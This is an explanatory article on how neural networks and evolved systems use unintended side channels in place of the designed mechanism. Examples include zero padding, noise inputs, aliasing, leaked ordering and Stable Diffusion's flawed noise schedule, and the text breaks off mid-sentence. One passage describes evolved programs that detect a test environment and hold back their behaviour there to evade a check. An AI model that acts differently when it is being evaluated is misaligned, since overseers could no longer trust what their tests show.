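# How neural networks use noise, padding and other side channels in place of the intended mechanism

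## What it means for a network to bypass the intended mechanism

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The people who build a network usually expect it to work in a particular way, for example by recognising a cow from its shape or answering a question by working through it. Some trained networks instead score well by using a part of the set-up that nobody meant them to use, such as a noise input, the blank border round an image, or memory left over from an earlier computation.

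### Thompson's circuit

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes an experiment that Adrian Thompson ran in 1996. He wanted a circuit that would output a steady high voltage for one of two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and zero volts for the other. He searched for one with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the best-scoring candidate designs.

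The candidate circuits ran on a real field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small logic cells that software can rewire. Thompson allowed each circuit 100 cells, but no clock or outside timing components. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every tenth of a millisecond or every millisecond, so the circuit had to measure intervals about five orders of magnitude longer than its cells' reaction times. Many people thought this was impossible. A string of 1,800 bits set each circuit's wiring. The procedure started with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and scored the circuit by the gap between its average output voltages for the two tones. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

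Thompson then ablated the circuit, disabling components and measuring what changed. He froze cells at constant values and left them frozen if performance did not suffer. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of those had no connected path to the output. Freezing the function of one of these unconnected cells ruined the circuit's performance, even though nothing received that function's output.

He showed that the unwired cells influence the circuit but could only guess how, suggesting the power-supply wiring and electromagnetic coupling as possible mechanisms. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* later linked the circuit's ability to track time to a subtle analogue property, "possibly parasitic capacitance", which is stray storage of charge between conductors.

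Thompson's best circuit did depend on the particular piece of silicon it evolved on, but less than its reputation suggests. When Thompson moved it to a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and 100 more generations restored the score. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) found stronger dependence in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, when they revived the method on modern chips and evolved an oscillator. The oscillator produced no measurable output on two other chips of the same model and ran at a completely different frequency on a third.

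Whether the circuit bypassed the intended mechanism depends on whose intentions we mean. The chip's makers meant the cells to act as logic gates, switching cleanly between 0 and 1, but Thompson had deliberately set that convention aside to see what the raw physics could do.

Bird and Layzell sought a ten-transistor oscillator, a circuit that would generate its own steady 25 kHz signal. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had apparently amplified radio signals from the laboratory's computers, and those signals stayed steady just long enough to satisfy the two-millisecond measurement. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only with the measuring oscilloscope plugged in, because current flowed to ground through it. This explanation is better supported than the radio one, since unplugging the oscilloscope stopped the circuit and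 a simulation that included the oscilloscope's resistance worked.

### Why training does not pick out a route

Most neural networks learn by a different procedure from Thompson's, but the same thing drives it. The designers choose a *loss*, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. The training program then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

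new weight = old weight − step size × (rate at which the loss changes with that weight)

The program repeats this many thousands of times or more. In reinforcement learning, the network acts and receives a *reward*, and the program shifts the weights to make highly rewarded actions more likely.

The formula does not measure how the network arrives at its outputs. Suppose two settings of the weights give identical outputs on every training example, one by recognising cows and the other by using some quirk of the set-up. Their losses are equal, so the loss gives no reason to prefer the first. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2022 that it is pervasive, and that models with equivalent training performance behave differently in use.

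*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) lists four influences on which solution a network learns when several fit the training data equally well: the architecture, the training data, the loss, and the method of adjusting the weights. The usual method tends to favour simple functions, and the most common loss for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor. So when the unintended mechanism is easier to learn, the network tends to learn it first, and there is then little pressure to learn the intended one.

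### Shortcuts, side channels and leaks

Geirhos and colleagues gave the phenomenon its usual name, shortcut learning, and a unified account, though they note that researchers had long studied parts of it under names such as dataset bias. In a toy example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes elsewhere, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

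At least three rules fit the original pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set can't show which rule the network learned. That requires pictures that differ systematically from the training set, and most standard benchmarks contain none.

The same thing happens outside toy problems. One system detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

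*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) formalizes the idea for robots that follow language instructions. Let *T* be the task named in the instruction, *U* the visual information the robot needs, *Z* an irrelevant visual cue and *A* the action. In the training data, the task and the cue share information (*I*(*T*;*Z*) > 0). The intended policy chooses *A* from *U* and *T*, while the shortcut policy chooses it from *U* and *Z*, so the cue replaces the instruction. Pairing one task's instruction with another task's cue shows which policy the robot has learned.

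In all of these examples, the misleading cue is in the data. This is the usual case, and *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) likewise traces shortcuts largely to dataset bias. The cases that follow are more unusual and need a few new terms.

The *intended mechanism* is the route from input to output that the designers meant the network to learn or the program to follow. A *side channel* is any path that gives the model usable information or computation the designers did not mean to provide. Side channels come from the architecture, the training procedure or the test setup. A *leak* is information about the answer that reaches the model through a side channel. A *shortcut* is any solution that scores well in training or testing without using the intended mechanism. It may use a side channel, or it may use a correlation in the data, such as recognizing cows by the grass behind them.

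This definition of a shortcut is a little wider than that of Geirhos and colleagues, who count a rule as a shortcut only if it fails on suitably different data. A shortcut that uses a side channel may never fail that way. For example, the circuit passes every test as long as the oscilloscope stays plugged in.

A rough way to tell a side channel from an ordinary cue is to keep the dataset, change the machinery around it, and see whether the cue remains. Photographs of cows still contain grass whatever network is trained on them, but the radio signals vanish when somebody switches off the computers. The distinction is blurry in places, because the positions of the stars and moons are in the data but a network's design determines whether it can use them. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not take that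 shortcut "by design". A side channel can undo this kind of guarantee.

Ordinary shortcuts and side channels need different repairs. More varied photographs may help with the grass but will do nothing about the oscilloscope. An engineer can, however, look for the point where a side channel enters and block it. Ordinary shortcuts are harder to target inside the network. Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found them spread across all the layers, with the shallow layers mostly encoding the spurious feature and the deep ones mostly losing the correct one.

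### Counting a leak in bits

One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, and *k* bits are needed to choose among 2<sup>*k*</sup>. A leak of one bit per example is therefore enough to answer every question in a yes-or-no test correctly.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, describes an experiment in which Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small networks that were supposed to learn, within a lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. The high-scoring networks had almost no connections and used little of their sensory input. The experimenters had strictly alternated food and poison, so the order leaked the answer. A network could get every object right by reversing its most recent reward, whatever object it was shown.

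Each object had two possible answers, and the correct one alternated, so after the first trial the order of presentation gave the full bit of information needed to answer. If the alternation had held only 90% of the time, the previous item would have given about 0.53 bits, leaving 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and choosing the opposite of the previous correct answer would have scored 90%. The researchers randomised the order, so the previous item no longer gave any information about the answer.

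*Channel capacity* is the most information, in bits, that a channel can carry, whether or not the model uses it. A single grey pixel with 256 possible levels has a capacity of 8 bits, enough to identify any one of 256 categories. In ordinary photographs no single pixel identifies the category, though Geirhos and colleagues cite decision rules that depend on one predictive pixel and ignore the rest of the image. A leak is impossible when the capacity is zero, but a large capacity shows only that one is possible.

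Closing a leak does not remove the selection pressure that made it useful. In another of the accounts that Lehman and colleagues collected, Charles Ofria studied self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. At every mutation he paused the system, measured the mutant in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds still rose. The test environment had a one-bit leak too. Its inputs were always the same, so they revealed whether a program was being tested, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared.

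Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, but copying speeds still rose. The programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

### What a channel can supply

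Bits are the right measure for some side channels and quite misleading for others, because channels supply different things.

Some side channels supply the answer. The alternation of food and poison did this, and so in a sense did the radio signals, which gave the circuit an existing oscillation to amplify. In modern networks, the answer can come from the *batch*, the group of examples that a network processes together in one step, if something about the other examples reveals an example's label.

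Other side channels give the network information about where in an image or sentence it is working, even though its design is meant to treat every position alike. A border of blank pixels can do this. Position is seldom the answer itself, but the network can use it as a substitute, as the stars and moons example shows.

A channel can also provide extra resources for computing the answer. Thompson's unwired cells are best understood this way. The tones came in random order, so their order could not reveal the answer, and the extra cells gave the circuit more physical machinery for working it out. A language model that writes a row of dots before its answer may be using them similarly. The dots contain no information about the question, but each one gives the network another round of computation, so an audit that checked only for leaks would not detect a problem.

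A bias in the training update is an unusual substitute for the intended mechanism. Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about which answers are right. But if the rule that turns rewards into weight changes is itself biased in some direction, training on these rewards can still move the network that way, and the result may look like learning.

Shuffling the examples can stop an answer from leaking through their order. It does nothing about spare working space or a lopsided update rule.

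### The tank legend

Stories of this kind spread easily, and some of them are false. In the most famous one, the US Army trains a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network succeeds, then fails in the field. Someone notices that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

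*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on gwern.net, collects versions of the tank story going back to the early 1990s and finds no primary source for any of them. The versions disagree on nearly every detail, including whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and whether the network relied on clouds, shadows, the time of day or differences in how a laboratory developed two rolls of film.

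The story probably began with a question from Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist. In a 2013 email, he recalled that about half a century earlier he had stood up after a talk on detecting tanks and suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did real research on tank detection at the time, at the company Philco-Ford. According to Kanal, it worked well enough that the Army classified the final reports, and the project's preliminary studies already used a processing step that removes overall brightness.

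The same essay also describes how a newer legend began. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to separate wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would notice the fault. A year later, a writer retold the story as if the fault had been accidental.

Even reliable collections of examples need careful reading. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. Their source is a personal communication from the early 1990s, confirmed by email in 2019. Lehman and colleagues, retelling Thompson's experiment, present "some type of subtle electromagnetic coupling" as established fact and say the circuit worked only at the laboratory's particular temperature. Thompson had named the coupling as one of two possibilities, and he had measured perfect behaviour across a range of ten degrees.

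## Image generators that read information from noise inputs and the pixel grid

Researchers at NVIDIA built StyleGAN2 to generate realistic pictures of faces and other subjects. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) showed that the network placed fine details partly by their position on the pixel grid, which nobody had intended. Karras and colleagues measured this fault and removed it in StyleGAN3, so the case is better documented than the tank legend.

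StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, and the discriminator receives only the finished images.

### The intended hierarchy

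StyleGAN2 starts from a 4×4 grid and repeatedly doubles its width and height until the image reaches full size. At each size, convolutions mix neighbouring values, and a simple function applied to each value separately adds new detail. This design suggests that coarse layers set the position of the head, later layers add the nose, and the last layers add the pores. If the head moves, the nose and pores should move with it.

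In practice, the coarse layers mostly controlled whether a fine detail appeared and had much less influence on where. Much of the fur and hair stayed at the same pixels while the animal or face moved underneath. Karras and colleagues call this "texture sticking". It is invisible in a single picture, so they averaged many images generated from nearly identical random inputs. The details should shift slightly between images and blur evenly in the average, but StyleGAN2's average still contained sharp fur. They also took the same short vertical strip of pixels from each frame of an animation and laid the strips side by side. The hairs appeared as horizontal streaks because they had hardly moved.

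### Four sources of position

A layer cannot distinguish the left of an image from the right using convolutions alone. Karras and colleagues identified four things that let it do so.

Image borders are the simplest source of information about position for an image generator. When a filter overlaps the edge of the grid, the program usually fills the missing positions with zeros, and a layer can detect those zeros. Image classifiers detect them too.

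StyleGAN2 adds a random number at every pixel in every layer to provide small variations, such as the arrangement of individual hairs. This per-pixel noise is fixed to the pixel grid, so any detail that forms around it also stays in place on the grid, even though the random pattern can't be used to tell which column a pixel is in.

Some generators also receive positional encodings, extra inputs that give the coordinates directly, typically as sine and cosine waves. Designers add these on purpose but don't intend later layers to use them to fix hairs at particular pixel positions.

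Aliasing is a much less obvious source of information about the pixel grid. A grid with *s* samples per unit of length can represent patterns of up to *s*/2 cycles per unit. Anything finer shows up as a false, coarser pattern whose shape depends on where the grid points fall. In StyleGAN2, the filters that enlarge the grid leave a faint trace of the old pixels, and the activation function applied to each value has a sharp corner, which creates detail too fine for the grid. These traces are weak, but training can lead the network to amplify them and combine traces from several resolutions into textures fixed to pixel coordinates.

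### Recovering a coordinate from six doublings

The crudest way to enlarge a grid is to copy each value, which leaves a trace of position. For example, doubling the row 5, 8, 3 gives 5, 5, 8, 8, 3, 3. A filter that subtracts each value from its right-hand neighbour then gives 0, 3, 0, −5, 0. If the new positions are numbered from zero, the result is always zero at even positions and usually nonzero at odd ones. One doubling therefore reveals whether a position is odd or even, which is one binary digit (bit) of its coordinate.

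Going from 4 pixels across to 256 takes six doublings, and each adds one binary digit to a pixel's column number. Column 150 of the final image, for example, grew out of column 4 in the 8-pixel grid, then columns 9, 18, 37 and 75 in the grids after that. With 0 for even and 1 for odd, the sequence from 4 to 150 is 010110, which is binary for 22. The pixel is therefore in column 22 of a block of 64 that grew out of one of the four original columns. Identifying that original column takes two more bits, which the network can get from the starting grid, where every position has its own learned values. Here it is column 2, and 2 × 64 + 22 = 150.

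Smoother methods of enlargement make the clues fainter, but Karras and colleagues found that the generator could still use them.

### Measuring the fault and removing it

The team's measure relies on equivariance, the property that moving the input moves the output in the same way and changes nothing else. They shifted the generator's input by a random amount and generated an image. Then they generated an image from the unshifted input and shifted the image instead. For a perfectly equivariant network the two images match wherever they overlap. The score, EQ-T (T for translation), expresses the mismatch in decibels:

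EQ-T = 10 × log<sub>10</sub>(4 / mean squared difference between the two images)

The 4 is the square of the range of pixel values, which run from −1 to 1. Each additional 10 dB corresponds to a mean squared difference ten times smaller. The team replaced StyleGAN2's starting grid with a set of waves that continue indefinitely in every direction, so that they could shift the input exactly. This version scored 16.23 dB, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.31 per pixel on a scale 2 wide.

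They then changed the network one step at a time, retraining it after each change. The table gives the results for photographs of faces 256 pixels wide. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the generated images as a group differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

| Change | EQ-T (dB) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with waves as its input | 16.23 | 4.79 |
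| Remove per-pixel noise | 15.81 | 4.54 |
| Simplify the generator | 19.47 | 5.21 |
| Add margins round the image; improve the enlarging filters | 24.62 | 6.02 |
| Filter the result of the sharp-cornered functions | 30.60 | 6.35 |
| Lower the filters' cutoff frequency | 43.90 | 4.78 |
| Let the network move and rotate its own input | 45.20 | 4.64 |
| Set the filters separately for each layer | 63.01 | 4.62 |

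"Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks" used a slightly larger canvas, with a margin of ten pixels, to keep edge effects outside the picture. It handled activation functions with sharp corners by temporarily doubling the resolution, applying the function, filtering out detail too fine for the original resolution, and then returning to that resolution. The two biggest gains came from filtering far more aggressively than image processing normally requires. For example, setting the filters layer by layer raised the first layer's suppression of unwanted frequencies from 42 dB to 480 dB.

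### Why removing the noise gained nothing

Per-pixel noise was one of the four sources of position, yet when Karras and colleagues removed it, the score fell slightly, from 16.23 to 15.81 dB. When they put the noise back into the finished network, the score fell from 63.01 to 24.46 dB, which means the mean squared difference became about 7,000 times as large.

The explanation is that the first time, the network could still get position from other channels, namely the borders, the weak filters and the sharp-cornered functions. Converted back from decibels, the mean squared difference was about 0.095 in the starting network and 0.014 in the finished network with its noise restored. If the contributions were additive, the noise would account for roughly a seventh of the original error, and removing it would have gained only about 0.7 dB. A retrained network can also make up for a lost channel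 by relying more on the others, which could easily cancel a gain that small. In the finished network without the noise, the mean squared difference was about 0.000002, so the same contribution was far larger than all the others.

Removing one channel may change nothing when others supply the same information, so the first test alone would have made the noise look harmless.

If the noise stayed fixed to the pixels while the input moved, it may account for part of the 7,000-fold increase, because it would make the two images differ even in a network that had never learned to use it as a landmark.

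EQ-T is also flawed because a generator that produced only plain grey images would get a perfect score. Something similar may have happened when the team restored one of StyleGAN2's training penalties, which discourages the image from changing as the random input changes. The penalty should encourage texture sticking, but EQ-T rose from 63.01 to 68.36 dB. The team suspects the images became slightly blurrier, and FID did worsen, from 4.62 to 5.00.

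### What the repaired network did instead

In tests at higher resolution, StyleGAN3 had better image quality than StyleGAN2, as measured by FID, on five of six datasets. On the sixth, a set of carefully aligned faces, its FID was slightly worse (2.79 against 2.70) and training took 42% longer.

StyleGAN3, the repaired network, still had to position details such as hairs, and it formed its own coordinate systems. StyleGAN2's internal feature maps seem to encode only signal strength, but some of StyleGAN3's encode phase, meaning how far along a repeating wave each point lies. Karras and colleagues interpret these patterns as coordinates for attaching details to an object's surface, as the intended hierarchy requires.

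The repair applied only to the generator. Teeth still fail to move properly when a generated head turns, and the team suspects that the discriminator gives higher scores to images with front teeth at particular pixels. For some pictures, such as retro computer graphics with deliberately jagged edges, a generator should use the pixel grid.

Other generators relied on the border for positional information they needed. *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs* (2020) attributes the ability of SinGAN, which learns from a single picture, to lay out sky and ground to the zeros around the image, which were not put there for that purpose. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2021) showed in *InfinityGAN* that such a dependence can fail in large images. When they enlarged the StyleGAN2 generator's input several times over, the middle of the picture was too far from any border and filled with repeated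 textures. Their own generator has no zero padding. Instead, a separate part that lays out the scene receives the coordinates directly, as repeating waves for the horizontal direction and a curve that levels off for the vertical one, because a landscape becomes all sky or all ground far enough up or down.

### A trace of the picture in the noise

In diffusion models, now the more common kind of image generator, noise can leak part of the answer itself. In training, a program mixes noise into real pictures and the model learns to undo the damage. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and cleans it up over a number of steps. The usual recipe for the noisy picture at step *t* is:

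*x*<sub>*t*</sub> = √*ᾱ*<sub>*t*</sub> × *x*<sub>0</sub> + √(1 − *ᾱ*<sub>*t*</sub>) × *ε*

Here *x*<sub>0</sub> is the clean picture, *ε* is random noise, and *ᾱ*<sub>*t*</sub> falls from almost 1 towards 0 as *t* rises, typically to 1,000. At the last step it should be exactly 0, because the model starts from pure noise when people use it. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, pointed out that in Stable Diffusion, a popular open model, it is not. Its value there is about 0.00466, which gives:

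*x*<sub>1000</sub> = 0.068265 × *x*<sub>0</sub> + 0.997667 × *ε*

Averaging over many points reveals the trace of the picture, even though the noise is about fifteen times stronger at any single point. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed picture, which for a 512×512 image consists of four planes of 64×64 numbers. The average of the 4,096 independent noise values in a plane typically differs from zero by 1/64, or about 0.016. If a plane's average before noise is added is 1, the trace shifts the noisy average by 0.068, more than four times that error.

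The leak can also be measured in bits, using Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, ½ log<sub>2</sub>(1 + signal-to-noise ratio). For a single point, the ratio is 0.0047, which allows about 0.003 bits. If averages vary by about one unit from picture to picture, the ratio for the average of a whole plane is 4,096 times higher, or about 19. That allows about 2.2 bits, enough to distinguish four levels of brightness.

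During training, Stable Diffusion learned to infer a picture's overall brightness from input that was supposed to be pure noise, and to preserve that brightness. When it generates a picture, it starts from real noise, which has an average close to zero, the value for medium brightness. According to Lin and colleagues, it therefore always produced pictures of roughly medium brightness, even for prompts such as "Solid black color".

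Stable Diffusion's leak existed only in training, unlike the one in the food-and-poison experiment. When the trained model generated images, the channel carried no information, but the model still relied on it.

Common sampling programs made the mismatch worse. When set to run ten of the 1,000 steps, some of them started at step 901, where the training inputs had contained even more of the picture.

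### Closing the leak or drowning it out

Lin and colleagues rescaled the schedule so that the last step contains no picture at all:

new √*ᾱ*<sub>*t*</sub> = (√*ᾱ*<sub>*t*</sub> − √*ᾱ*<sub>1000</sub>) × √*ᾱ*<sub>1</sub> / (√*ᾱ*<sub>1</sub> − √*ᾱ*<sub>1000</sub>)

This leaves the first step unchanged and sets the last to zero. But Stable Diffusion was trained to predict the noise, and when the input is only noise it can simply copy the input. They therefore changed the target to a mixture of noise and picture, √*ᾱ*<sub>*t*</sub> × *ε* − √(1 − *ᾱ*<sub>*t*</sub>) × *x*<sub>0</sub>, which at the last step depends only on the picture. They also made the sampler start from the last step, and scaled down the setting that strengthens the prompt's influence because it had begun to overexpose the images.

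To test the fixes, they trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 for a further 50,000 steps on the same data with and without them. The model trained with the fixes produced properly black and white backgrounds, and its FID was 21.66, compared with 22.96 without them (lower is better). The official model scored 23.76, so some of the improvement over it came from the extra training. They made all four changes together, so the FID figures don't show how much each one contributed.

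An earlier remedy, called offset noise, leaves the noise schedule unchanged. During training, it adds the same random amount to every point in a channel, which masks the leak without removing it. The average of the noisy picture is no longer a reliable guide to the average of the clean one, so the model learns to ignore it and can generate very dark and very bright pictures. Lin and colleagues object that the brightness may no longer match that of real images, and they call offset noise a trick that leaves the underlying problem in place.

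The flawed schedule remained in use well after it was first described. *SDXL-Lightning* (2024) reports that SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, also has the flaw, and that it does the most damage when a model generates a picture in only a few steps. Its fix is to use pure noise as the input at the schedule's last step during training and leave the rest of the schedule unchanged. *DidSee* (2025) found that the same leak harms a system that fills in missing depth measurements for robots, because an error at the first step carries through all the later ones. *Proto-LeakNet* (2025) uses the leftover signal to help identify which generator made a synthetic face.

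Stable Diffusion 3.5 has a corrected schedule, but *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models* (2025) found that it still has a related fault. The researchers ran models backwards from real photographs to find the noise that would generate each one, then averaged *N* of these noises. Averaging cancels what is random and keeps what the noises share. When the average is rescaled to the normal size of a noise input, any shared trace should grow in proportion to √*N*, and it did in both an old version of Stable Diffusion and version 3.5. Version 3.5 also produced degraded pictures from large averages. The researchers suggest that imperfect training could be another source of the trace.

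### What the starting noise decides

Even without a leak, the starting noise has to affect the picture, because it makes pictures from the same prompt differ. Designers meant it to provide this variety, but it also determines quite a lot of the content, which they expected to come from the prompt.

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) describes a classifier that predicts a generated image's seed, the number used to produce the noise, with more than 99.9% accuracy. Some seeds consistently produced greyscale images, and others produced prominent skies or borders.

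Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, traced the effect to particular patches of noise. They generated pictures from 20,000 noise samples, using 25 prompts for five kinds of object, and located the objects with an object detector. For nearly a tenth of the samples, a sports ball appeared in almost the same place in all five pictures generated from prompts for one. When they cut out the noise at such places and pasted it into other samples, an object often appeared at the new location. Most of these patches produced an object there more often than freshly drawn noise with the same mean and variance (8% of the time) or patches taken at random (1%).

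A detector trained to predict the position of objects from the noise alone scored 0.325 on a standard measure of detection accuracy, against 0.201 for a detector trained on shuffled labels. When the detector also had to identify the object, its score fell to 0.091. This suggests that the noise patches determine where an object goes and the prompt determines what it is.

The prompt and the noise can conflict. Ban and colleagues asked for objects on the right-hand side while using noise with a strong patch on the left. 35.0% of the pictures followed the prompt, and 32.5% followed the noise. When the patch was on the right, 63.5% came out as requested. The noise therefore acts as a side channel, supplying a position that competes with the one in the prompt.

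Coarse patterns in the noise affect the picture most. In *Colorful-Noise*, Cohen, Abramovich and Shamir (2026) split ten noise samples into coarse, medium and fine patterns and recombined them in all 1,000 possible ways, using SDXL and a single prompt. The pictures fell into groups according to the source of the coarse part, which set the layout and colours, while the fine part made little visible difference. This fits the leak rather well, since SDXL's flawed schedule leaks the coarsest patterns. But their method of steering a picture by editing the coarse noise also worked on Flux, with more tuning. Flux belongs to a family of models that normally train on pure noise at the last step, so the schedule is probably only part of the explanation.

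Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Determinism of Randomness* that very many noises lead to pictures with the same meaning, so most small changes to the noise affect only incidental details, and a small set of directions accounts for nearly all changes in meaning. To find one such direction, they compare the model's first prediction with and without the prompt. In three recent models, more than 96% of this difference lay within the estimated set of sensitive directions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they built the estimate from a sample of directions that included the difference itself. The better evidence is that moving the noise in this direction changed the picture's meaning more than moving it in any of the random directions they tried, and that small changes in this direction made pictures follow their prompts more closely.

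### Sticking textures in diffusion models

Texture sticking reappeared when people applied diffusion models to video. If a program reuses the same noise for every frame, textures stick to the screen, and if it draws new noise each time, they flicker. *How I Warped Your Noise* (2025) avoids both problems by moving the noise along with the objects. In models that work on compressed pictures, the moved noise matches the compressed values imperfectly. *On Equivariance and Fast Sampling in Video Diffusion Models* (2025) followed three points through a video and found that their compressed values varied much more from frame to frame than their colours or the noise attached to them. The researchers mix in some independent noise to account for the difference.

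StyleGAN3's filters don't transfer easily either. In *Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), researchers added similar filters to the network that compresses and decompresses pictures for Stable Diffusion. The decompressing half's score on a measure similar to EQ-T fell from 29.02 dB with random weights to 24.61 dB after training. The researchers think the borders and the sharp-cornered functions still leaked a little, and that training amplified the leak because the leak helped with the task.

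They therefore added an equivariance penalty to the loss, equal to the squared difference between the output for a shifted input and the shifted output for the original input. This raised the decompressor's score to 33.88 dB. They applied the same penalty to the network that removes the noise, added filters to it, and changed its attention layers, through which each point gathers information from all the others. The complete system's score rose from 21.69 to 28.06 dB, with the attention change used during image generation in both cases. Unlike StyleGAN3's repair, this one clearly reduced image quality, with FID worsening from 14.91 to 19.05. With the penalty but without the filters in the noise-removing network, FID was 39.14.

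Image borders also affect what diffusion models generate. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) derived what a model would generate if each pixel depended only on its immediate surroundings and could get its position only from the zeros padded around the image. The predictions closely matched the images that small trained networks produced from the same noise. When the researchers removed the border by joining each edge of the image to the opposite one, a model trained on handwritten digits produced more texture-like images with fewer recognisable digits.

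On photographs of faces, a version of the theory in which every point has access to its exact location was better at predicting the pictures made by one type of network. That network's layers can take in the entire 32×32 image, including the border, whereas those of the other type cover at most 17×17 pixels. Eyes and mouths appear in much the same place throughout the dataset, so working out the exact location from the border probably helped.

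## Networks that work out position from padding, lens fringes and attention masks

The padding around the image border that helped small diffusion models place eyes and mouths also gives image classifiers information about position. Researchers have measured this effect more closely in classifiers, but they disagree about how strong it is and whether it does harm. Networks can also get position from sources other than padding. One network located patches of photographs by the colour fringes that camera lenses leave, and language models can recover word order from the attention mask, which limits the words each calculation can use.

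### How a row of zeros marks the edge

For a single row of pixels, a convolution with a three-weight filter computes:

output(*i*) = *a* × input(*i* − 1) + *b* × input(*i*) + *c* × input(*i* + 1)

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* do not depend on the position *i*, so identical neighbourhoods give identical outputs anywhere in the input. Designers want this equivariance because a network that has learned to detect a cat on the left of a picture will also detect one on the right.

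At the ends of the row, zero padding supplies the missing neighbour. Suppose the input is a blank row of seven pixels, all with the value 1, and every layer adds up three neighbours:

| Stage | Values along the row |
|---|---|
| Input | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| After layer 1 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| After layer 2 | 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5 |
| After layer 3 | 13, 22, 26, 27, 26, 22, 13 |

The dip at the ends spreads one pixel inward with each layer. After three layers, the values 13, 22, 26 and 27 give the distance to the nearest end, even though the input was blank and every position used the same filter. With a lopsided filter, the output can also differ between left and right. For example, subtracting each pixel's left-hand neighbour from it turns the blank row into 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Real networks also shrink the grid between layers, so the effect of the edge spreads across a picture in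 far fewer layers.

### Reading position out of a classifier

*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (Islam, Jia and Bruce, 2020) tests whether trained classifiers contain position information. It uses a probe, a small network that learns to read one quantity from the internal values of another network whose weights stay fixed. For every photograph, the probe had to produce the same image, a ramp of brightness rising from left to right. The ramp is unrelated to the photograph's content, so the probe needs position information to reproduce it.

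The score is a rank correlation, where 1 means the pixels come out in the right order and 0 means no relation. A probe scored 0.012 when it worked directly on the photographs. It scored 0.742 on the internal values of VGG16 and 0.933 on those of ResNet-152, two standard classifiers. The scores were at least as high for all-black pictures (0.751 and 0.987), which rules out clues such as sky at the top or a person in the middle.

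Position was also easier to read from deeper layers, as expected from the spreading dip. In VGG16 the score rose from 0.101 for the first of five groups of layers to 0.657 for the last. Deeper groups generally have more channels for the probe to use, but the score also rose between the last two groups, which have the same number.

When the researchers removed VGG16's padding, the probe's score fell from 0.742 to 0.381. They had not retrained the network, so some of the fall may be due to general damage to the network. They avoided that problem with the reverse test, in which they added a border of zeros to the probe. This raised its score on raw photographs from 0.012 to 0.274, and a border two pixels wide raised it to 0.397.

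In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) retrained a small five-layer network with several kinds of padding. Zero padding scored 0.406. Reflection padding, which fills the border with a mirror image of the nearby pixels, scored 0.212, hardly more than the 0.204 for no padding at all. Circular padding, which copies pixels from the opposite edge, fell in between at 0.296, perhaps because the copied pixels seldom match the pixels next to them.

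### Training strengthens the pattern

In *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue that the probe is too noisy to support such rankings. When they trained five copies of each network, the probe's scores varied more between copies than between kinds of padding. For VGG-19 with zero padding, the average score fell from 0.518 before training to 0.142 after, which would mean that training removed most of the position information.

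Their own measure needs no probe. They cut pieces out of 480 large satellite images and ran each piece through a network twice, once with ordinary padding and once with the real surroundings in place of the padding. Any difference between the two sets of internal values comes from the padding. They averaged its size over all the images and compared it with how much the values normally vary across a picture:

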